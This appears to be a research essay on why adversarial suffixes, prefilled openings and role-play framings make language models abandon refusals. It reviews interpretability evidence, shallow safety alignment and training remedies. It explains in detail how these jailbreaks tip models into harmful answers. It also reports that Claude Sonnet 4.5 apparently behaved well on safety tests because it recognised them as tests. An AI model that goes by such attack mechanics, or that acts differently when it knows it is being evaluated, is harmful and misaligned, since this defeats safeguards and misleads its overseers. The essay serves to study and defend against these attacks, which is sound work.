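# Can mechanistic interpretability explain why a small change to a prompt unlocks a whole harmful answer?

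## The puzzle and the parts of a language model it involves

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that make chat assistants train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are long and elaborate, but sometimes a user whose harmful request was refused only has to change or add a few words, and the model writes out the whole answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model, so it is an obvious field to look to for the reason.

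Much of the research concerns three kinds of change. An adversarial suffix is a short, often meaningless string that an attacker adds after the request. A prefilled opening is the first few words of the reply, which the attacker supplies and the model continues. A role-play framing wraps the request in a story or a persona. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks as failures of invariance, because the refusal disappears when only the surface of the prompt changes and the harmful intent stays the same.

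The "same intent" part matters because a refusal can also disappear when the request itself changes. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. Willison (2026) recounts that researchers asked the model to review insecure code for security flaws, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said this was just "the model working as intended". Either way, the case is a poor example of the puzzle, since asking for a fix and asking for a list of flaws are arguably different requests. Suffixes and prefilled openings are better examples because the harmful request can stay in the prompt word for word.

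Researchers have found many internal differences that accompany successful jailbreaks. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) still describe the question in their title, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, as open.

### Kolter's 2023 demonstration

Zico Kolter (2023), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a clear early account of the puzzle in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk with a live demonstration. He asked ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) for a tutorial on hotwiring a car, which he said it would always refuse. He then sent the request with an adversarial suffix attached, and the model wrote the tutorial, adding that hotwiring is illegal. He had warned the audience that the attack worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break.

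Kolter's group searched for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, meaning a few words that agree to the request and restate it. The search did not reward any of the content that comes after. Yet when the model continued from that opening, it gave the full answer, and the answer fitted the request even though one suffix served for many different requests. Kolter's explanation was that the model, once convinced to open that way, goes ahead. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it leaves unexplained what happens in the model when it is "convinced".

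Suffixes that Kolter's group had found on openly available models sometimes also worked on ChatGPT, whose internals the group could not see. Kolter said he did not know why, and guessed that the models had learned similar things from similar internet text. He also co-authored Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), which links this kind of transfer to the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activity whose removal reduces refusal.

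Newer models resist such attacks better than GPT-3.5 did. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, Kolter attributed this to explicit training against attacks, since making a model bigger does little by itself to help it resist them. He nevertheless called the problem unsolved.

### The idea of a single thread

One hopeful idea is that refusal depends on very little inside the model, perhaps a single mechanism, since such a small change to the prompt can undo it so completely. If so, interpretability researchers might find that mechanism, and developers could monitor or strengthen it.

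Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed a similar hope in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the only way to discover a jailbreak at present is by trying, whereas with a view of the inside "we might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". This doesn't require a single thread, because a complete map of a thousand scattered mechanisms would work just as well. The thread idea adds the hypothesis that the mechanism is simple, which experiments can test.

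There is some reason to take this idea seriously, because one suffix can unlock answers to many unrelated requests, which is easier to explain if all those refusals share a part. But a small cause does not imply a small mechanism. A one-character typo can stop a large program from running, even though the program's whole function isn't in that character. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a model may encode refusal in a complicated way across many layers and components. Finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing would not show that this direction is the whole mechanism.

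In the Latent Space interview, Kolter said that interpretability is very far behind what models can do. Researchers test small hypotheses in isolation, and he didn't think the work had become a science yet. He had recently become optimistic, though, because AI coding agents can now run many of these experiments.

### How a transformer writes a reply

The models in question are transformers, the design behind most current chat assistants. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

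$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Inside the model, each token position has its own list of numbers, and the model updates that list layer by layer. An activation is the list that the model computes at a given layer and position. The running list, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. A standard layer adds to the stream twice, once from its attention heads and once from its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron):

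$$h' = h_{\text{old}} + \text{Attn}(h_{\text{old}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It scores each available position for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted blend to the current position's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers. The MLP then transforms the activation at each position separately, for example by combining the information the heads copied there. Because heads and MLPs only add to the stream, its value at the last layer equals the token's starting values plus the output of every component. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, since it lets researchers break the computation into contributions from individual components.

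In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which limits where each attack can act. A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can affect only later positions, which are its own tokens, the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and the reply. The model predicts the first token of the reply from the last position before it, the only one that can attend to the entire input. A role-play framing placed before the request can also change the activations at the request's tokens, because they can attend to it. A prefilled opening acts only from the start of the reply onwards.

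A transformer also has no separate record of which tokens it generated. If the preceding text is identical, the activations are identical, whoever supplied the words. In his talk, Kolter said that getting the model to generate an agreeable opening works much better than faking one, because a faked opening is "not internal to the model". He may well be right that it works better, but his explanation can't be quite right. A more likely reason is that when the model generates the opening, the suffix is still in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. A faked opening may also reach the model in a different format from a real one.

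Kolter's group pushed up only the first few factors in the product above, the ones for the agreeable opening. This splits the puzzle into two questions. The tipping question is why a small change to the prompt tips the model from refusing into complying. The continuation question is why the rest of the harmful answer follows once the reply has begun that way.

Explaining why a model begins a harmful answer does not necessarily explain why it continues. When an attacker prefills the opening, the start of the reply is already set, and mostly the continuation is left to explain. A model can also begin an answer without completing it. Kolter said that about two months before his talk, the attack had stopped working on ChatGPT for a while, and ChatGPT would start to write and then back out. He suspected that this came from a separate moderation system outside the model, which OpenAI later removed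 because it interfered with ordinary use.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in internet text (about 10 trillion tokens, by Kolter's rough 2023 figure). Some of that text describes how to do harmful things. Developers then train the base model further as an assistant. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, they show it harmful requests paired with refusals as the correct completion. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in general from a limited number of these examples.

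Other methods work from comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score responses, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model on pairs of better and worse responses, without a scoring model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a case of reinforcement learning for safety. The developers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write eight responses to each harmful prompt in a training set that included plain requests and jailbreaks. They discarded every prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, because in this kind of training the model learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

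*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) stresses that a model's refusal policy depends on the examples its developers use to train it, as well as on the training method. This could partly explain why a small change to a prompt unlocks a harmful answer. The model may have learned to refuse the forms of request that were common in its training, and the change may put the request in a less common form.

These methods all adjust the model's weights until its outputs improve, without specifying where in the network refusal should sit. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the choice of method affects how a model computes refusal. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen3) to refuse, using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and a form of preference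 optimisation. The reasoning-based training produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The model's architecture also had an effect, including on how reliably refusal could be steered. If refusal depends on a single mechanism, that mechanism may therefore differ between two models that refuse the same requests.

Kolter argued that refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. He said developers have "plastered over" it with an intention not to reveal it, which an attacker can get around in the right situation. Jeffrey Ladish, a guest on episode 30 of the podcast AXRP (2024), made a similar point about models that stop refusing after a little further training. He said the original safety training was "not unlearning" and the information is all still there. The host, Daniel Filan, found it strange that refusal is so hard to learn but so easy to stop.

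Kolter and Ladish are probably right that the knowledge is still in the model. A model can't give correct instructions without the relevant information, so a jailbreak that yields a correct answer shows that the information survived, though Kolter admitted he had no idea whether his tutorial would start a car. This explains why there is something to unlock, but not why a few tokens are enough to unlock it, so both questions remain.

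### Tools for looking inside

The experiments repeatedly use three methods. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. Ablation means switching off a component or a direction in the activations to see what changes. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to test their effects.

Patching suits this puzzle particularly well. A researcher can run a model on a request it refuses, run it again on the jailbreak version, and copy the activation at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the model now refuses, that activation carried something the refusal depends on. A probe supports a weaker conclusion. It can show that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but as Barez and colleagues explain, later layers may never use it.

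Some newer work studies units finer than whole components. These units, called features, are interpretable and are extracted from a model's activations with a trained dictionary. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each of its attribution graphs maps which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

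These tools fit the tipping question better than the continuation question. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain why a model produced one specific token, and Barez and colleagues say it remains hard to explain behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. A common shortcut is to judge refusal by the first token of the reply. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on such a measure and identifies it as the method's main limitation. Refusals often begin with "I", but so do many compliant answers. When the refused prompt and the jailbreak lead to the same first token, the measure shows almost no difference between the refusal and the compliant answer.

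## What an explanation would have to show

Kolter's remark that a model goes ahead once it is "convinced" is a bit like sports commentary. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made this comparison in a Lawfare podcast, *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025). If Serena Williams misses a shot, a commentator might blame distraction or an old injury. A mechanistic account would describe where she stepped, how low she swung and which muscle fibres contracted too slowly. It would have to be right about the causes, not merely make sense to listeners.

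Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require an explanation to be falsifiable.

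### The tests

Suppose a researcher proposes that a model refuses only when a certain signal is strong at the last position before the reply, and that adversarial suffixes work by weakening that signal. This hypothesis is precise enough to test.

An explanation should predict which unseen prompts will make the model answer instead of refusing. To test this, a researcher measures the proposed signal on new suffixes and predicts, before the model writes anything, which ones will lead to a full answer. These predictions should beat a crude guess, such as "the stranger the suffix looks, the better it works". Sharkey and colleagues list explaining adversarial examples among the ways to validate an interpretation, and by that standard a good theory of refusal should already imply when refusal fails.

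If refusal depends on the signal, erasing the signal should make the model comply with the plain request, without the suffix. If the model still refuses, the result is harder to interpret, because networks often have backup components that may take over when one is switched off. Refusal can therefore survive the loss of the part that normally produces it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to reverse engineering.

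Restoring the signal should restore the refusal when the researcher patches it from the refused run into the jailbroken one. Barez and colleagues give a standard score for this kind of experiment. If $R$ is the refusal rate, it becomes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{jailbroken}}}{R_{\text{plain}} - R_{\text{jailbroken}}}$$

If the model refuses 90% of plain requests, 10% of requests with a suffix and 50% after patching, the recovery score is 40/80, or one half. The score becomes unstable when the plain and jailbroken runs barely differ on the researcher's measure, which is a real risk for measures based on the first token.

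Matched controls should not have the same effect. Almost any large disturbance can change what a model writes, so the researcher should also patch in a random vector of the same size and an activation from a harmless prompt. If either one restores the refusal just as well, the signal is not specific to refusing harm. One patching result on the opening words of replies failed a harmless control of this kind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own decisions, proposes a stricter control for directions fitted to labelled data. The researcher shuffles the labels, fits the direction again, and checks whether the meaningless direction works equally well. The paper also warns that when a researcher tries one method after another until something works, the eventual success is not evidence. This seems slightly too strong. A direction found by searching needs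 to be tested on fresh prompts, but success there would be evidence.

A complete explanation also traces the change from the altered tokens to the output. In the invented case, the researcher would need to find which attention heads carry information from the suffix to the last position, how that information weakens the signal, and how later layers turn a weak signal into an agreeable first word. Batson described a small example of such a trace, in which an Anthropic model wrote a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The experiment tested and refuted Batson's expectation that the model would choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line.

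Finally, researchers should state how much their explanation leaves out. They often present a mechanism as a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task while fitting individual prompts poorly. If restoring the signal brings back refusal on 70 suffixed prompts out of 100, the researcher should report the other 30, since an attacker needs only one of them, and look at what they have in common.

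### Reading a property, controlling it and relying on it

Much of the evidence about refusal comes from probes and from adding or removing directions in a model's activations. Neither method shows by itself what normally causes a model to refuse.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example. A successful probe shows that an activation $h$ carries information about whether the model will refuse:

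$$p(\text{refuse} \mid h) \neq p(\text{refuse})$$

This supports the claim that someone can decode refusal from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes it. For instance, an earlier layer might detect words about weapons, which could trigger refusal by one route and leave a trace in $h$ by another. A probe could read the trace almost perfectly, yet erasing it would not change whether the model refuses. *What Would Falsify It?* calls such information "encoded but inert". Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then need to check by other means.

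An intervention gives stronger evidence because the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and watches what happens. The relevant quantity is then $p(\text{refuse} \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" marks a change the researcher imposed and did not merely observe. In steering, a common version of this, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activation:

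$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

If refusals become more common as $\alpha$ grows, $v$ can be used to control refusal, but the model may not use $v$ this way without intervention. Joshi and colleagues note that a steering direction may mix several concepts, that other directions may work too, and that its effect may rely on a shortcut outside the model's natural computation. The evidence would be stronger if $v$ worked across very different sets of prompts with few side effects. It would also be stronger if the model's own activations moved along $v$ when a jailbreak succeeds, by about the amount needed to turn a refusal into an answer.

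Google DeepMind gives the refusal direction as an example of a testable claim. If a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply. Compliance would be evidence for the claim, but the model would also comply if the direction instead carried information about harm that a separate refusal mechanism needs.

Published claims often go further than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second audit, of 30 papers, found a similar pattern. The findings may still be right. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's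 unsettled vocabulary, and a paper can state its assumptions without giving them a section. Still, calling something "the refusal mechanism" implies that it is the only one, which often hasn't been tested.

### One prompt, one kind of jailbreak, or all of them

An explanation also needs a stated scope. The narrowest kind covers a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, and identifies what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Research on minimal explanations of single jailbreaks takes this approach. A good explanation of this kind is informative about that run of the model, but Joshi and colleagues stress that it need not apply to any other input.

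An explanation of one class of jailbreak, such as adversarial suffixes, has to hold for requests and suffixes that weren't used to find it. It can be true of the class on average and still fail for a particular prompt, for the same reason that a circuit can. A researcher could also explain ten suffixes individually and find that each works for a different reason, which would leave the class without a common explanation.

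An explanation of jailbreaks in general would have to cover suffixes, prefilled openings, role-play framings and attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is much harder because the attacks begin to affect the model's computation at different places. Their effects may converge at some later point, and a general explanation could then describe what happens there. If they don't converge, there may only be separate explanations for different attacks. Experiments on known attacks cannot settle this alone. Joshi and colleagues say that changing refusal under tested conditions does not justify a claim about novel jailbreaks. Amodei's hope of systematically blocking all jailbreaks depends on an explanation this general.

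### Whether such explanations are attainable

Researchers disagree about how much of this anyone can achieve. The ambitious approach is reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this is necessary because models can solve problems in ways that people would not think to look for. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. A suffix might work for a similarly unfamiliar reason, and a researcher who searched only for familiar concepts such as "harmful request" would miss it.

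*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending this approach, compares it to using a proper debugger on a faulty program after struggling with scattered clues. It argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. As evidence of progress, the essay cites a 2022 explanation of one simple language behaviour, which used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs. Newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in the older circuit has 64 channels). However, the newer work trained special models to be easy to interpret, rather than explaining a model that already existed. The essay also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of. Amodei was nevertheless willing in 2025 to bet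 on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027.

Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor units of explanation. Features are easier to interpret, but the dictionaries that extract them lose information. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some methods collect the lost information in error nodes, which include it in the analysis but don't explain it.

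Sharkey and colleagues also note that dictionaries trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. A researcher using a general-text dictionary could therefore wrongly conclude that a model has no such feature. Sharkey and colleagues criticize "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are easy to study. Refusing a request or writing a page of instructions is much messier than the tasks usually studied.

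The best-known sceptical statement is Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. They doubt anyone can compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation a person can hold in mind, and they argue that compression loses the edge cases, where the risks often lie. They also think the field's record is poor. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in the Chinchilla model, and a slight change in the task's format made those neurons less effective. Features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of trained dictionary, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

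The point about edge cases is serious here because jailbreaks are edge cases. It is a stronger objection to explaining jailbreaks in general than to explaining why one class of suffix works, which doesn't require an account of the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to building explanations up from small components. They favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which is close to what research on refusal directions does.

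Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This only partly answers the objection, because full access makes experiments easy to run but does not guarantee simple results. Potts also admits to having no example yet of interpretability making AI safer.

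Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a position in between. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team gave up on complete reverse engineering and now judges its work by results on practical tasks. The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach will eventually work, but considers it one bet among several.

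Against this position, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that demanding a clear payoff steers people away from deep science, and another answered that most progress in the world comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that the work that survives will be whatever beats a benchmark, whether or not it explains anything.

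That worry applies to jailbreaks. A monitor might catch every known adversarial suffix by detecting strange-looking text, which would be useful but wouldn't explain why the model complies. However, Google DeepMind also counts making a falsifiable prediction as a practical task, including predicting which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. By that standard, the ambitious and the pragmatic researchers would both want someone to predict, before running the model, which new prompts will make it stop refusing.

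## Experiments on the opening words of a reply

Researchers know more about the continuation question than about the tipping question, because they can fix the opening of a reply and watch what the model writes next. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked how far into a reply the effects of safety training reach. They compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models. These models are several generations old and their scores are out of date, but later researchers still build on the measurements.

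### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write an answer to each. They then fed these answers, token by token, to a chat model and its base model, and compared what the two predicted next. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, it is:

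$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ the model could write next. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, each chat model predicted the next words much as its base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

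The divergence alone is weak evidence, because text tends to become more predictable as it goes on, and two models will agree on an obvious next word however they were trained. Qi and colleagues also tested behaviour, and those results are stronger evidence.

The researchers first tested base models, which had no safety training, by starting their replies with a refusal. Without this opening, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully and the Gemma base model 85.4%. When the replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Presumably the base models had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually goes on declining. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few such words likely, and Llama-2-7B-Chat did begin 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

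The researchers then did the reverse and gave the chat models the opening of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered these instructions harmfully on its own. It did so 42.1% of the time when given five tokens, 51.5% with ten and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

The product rule for the probability of a reply shows how a model can look safe and still behave this way. For a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$:

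$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product zero by pushing only the first factor to zero. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at one, so the model would never give the answer in an ordinary test but would always give it once somebody supplied the first token.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the same view. Further training on harmful examples normally destroys refusal, and it raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

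### Why training concentrates there

Qi and colleagues think the training data are partly responsible. People who write example replies don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never trained to recover from one.

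Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a reason based on how models learn. They paired the same harmful requests with a refusal and with a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to each next token. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, showing that the base models could already continue either one well. A model learns little from words it already predicts well, so training on refusals mostly changes its predictions for their opening words.

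They also prove a version of this. Suppose the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then, for a constant $C$ that depends on the model, the sensitivity of its later predictions to a change in the weights is at most:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, training barely changes the later predictions. However, Lyu and colleagues describe measured probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the square root equals one, so the bound is $C$, which holds for any prediction. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, and the evidence for real models comes from the measurement.

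The argument also applies best to refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model never sees the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no learning signal there, not a weak one. The missing examples that Qi and colleagues describe explain that case better. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise found that safety training changes the model most at early positions and leaves it close to the base model at later ones.

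### A worked example

An invented example shows how a small change at the start can have a large effect on the whole reply. Suppose a model chooses between just two openings, a refusal and an agreeable one, and gives each a score. If the refusal's score is higher by $g$, the chance of refusing is:

$$p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of +2 gives an 88% chance of refusal, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. A change to the prompt that moves the gap from +2 to −2 leaves the model intact. It moves the gap past the point where the two openings are equally likely, which is where the chance of refusal changes fastest.

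Suppose that a model which has begun to answer has a 0.5% chance of switching to a refusal at each word. The chance that it completes a 100-word answer is then $0.995^{100}$, or 61%. The model therefore gives the full answer about 7% of the time before the change to the prompt (12% × 61%) and about 53% of the time afterwards (88% × 61%). If developers could raise the chance of switching to 3% per word, the model would complete only 5% of the answers it begins, and the changed prompt would succeed about 4% of the time.

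A rate of 0.5% is in a realistic range. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied harmful openings of different lengths and checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal fell from about 100% to below 10% in a range of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but with 100 tokens supplied it refused less than 25% of the time. If the chance of refusal is the same at each of the 50 tokens, these upper limits are about 0.2% and 0.6% per token.

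But real models don't return to refusing at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal became rarer as the supplied text got longer, falling to near zero in most of the models. The rate may also depend on where the model is in a sentence. In a jailbreak that Anthropic researchers traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku returned to refusing only after finishing a sentence.

### Teaching a model to turn back

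If models continue harmful answers because they were never trained to stop partway through, developers can train them to do so. Qi and colleagues tried this with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came straight after the request, as usual. In the other half, between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer came first, so the reply broke off mid-instruction and declined. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

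| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilled opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, same instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Retraining made the model's replies only slightly worse. In a standard comparison against an older model, judges preferred the retrained model's replies 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. The retrained model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, as the researchers intended.

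The remedy worked much better against prefilled openings than against suffixes. If a suffix did nothing except produce an agreeable opening, a model trained to recover from such openings should have recovered in both cases. A suffix may do more than that, since it stays in the prompt throughout the reply. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model was trained on prefilled openings but not on suffixes.

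Later tests showed that the remedy also becomes less effective further into a reply. Lyu and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same way, but always with 50 tokens of harmful text. The retrained model gave harmful answers in 3.8% of cases after a 25-token harmful opening and in 20.9% after a 100-token one. When they inserted harmful text partway through a refusal, the model returned to the harmful answer in 18.4% to 34.3% of cases, depending on the length of the inserted text. The retraining had taught it to recover mainly at the position used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with the original remedy refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text.

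These failures suggest that "shallow" doesn't quite describe the problem. In the test where the reply already contained a refusal, a short harmful passage redirected the reply even though it had started safely and stayed safe for a while. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is the model's tendency to continue whatever it has most recently begun, however far into the reply it is.

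How shallow a model's safety alignment is depends on its training, and newer methods extend it further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimisation with a version that presents its examples in stages. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly, and models trained this way resisted prefilled openings better.

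*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request before committing to a decision. The effect of training is spread over the assessment and peaks around the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new one. The model still tended to follow its earlier commitment, but it now made that commitment after assessing the request.

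### What happens inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write and the probabilities they assign. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, looked at the activations. Kwon gave each of four small open models a set of harmful requests, first on their own and then with the same short, agreeable opening to the reply already supplied. Kwon used two larger models as checks.

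| Model | Parameters | Refusal, plain request | Refusal, prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, which could count a vague or broken reply as compliance. To check, Kwon read longer replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 50 of the requests. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 were coherent harmful answers.

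A probe on the last token of the prompt classified the requests as harmful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its average score was 0.975 for the harmful requests the model went on to answer and 0.055 for harmless ones. The opening words of the reply could not have changed this score because they come after the prompt. The model answered these requests even though its activations clearly represented them as harmful, which fits other evidence that models carry separate signals for harm and for refusal.

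The harm signal still had some influence. Kwon also tried a weaker opening, and the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered 29. When a refused request was compared with an answered one, the refused request had the higher probe score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. With the stronger opening, the model answered almost every request, whatever its score.

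#### Restoring the harm signal

Kwon then asked whether refusal would return if the harm signal were present in the reply as well as in the prompt. To test this, Kwon steered Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the direction the probe used to recognise harm to the model's activations at chosen positions in the reply. Adding it over the first half brought refusal back in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it over the whole reply (41%). Adding it over the second half at double strength brought refusal back in only 6%.

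The reply in this experiment is only 22 tokens long, with four supplied and 18 written by the model, so its first half ends at the eleventh token. The experiment shows that the first dozen or so tokens matter more than the next dozen, but it can't show anything about the middle of a long answer. A model that starts to refuse after the eleventh token may also have too few tokens left to write a recognisable refusal.

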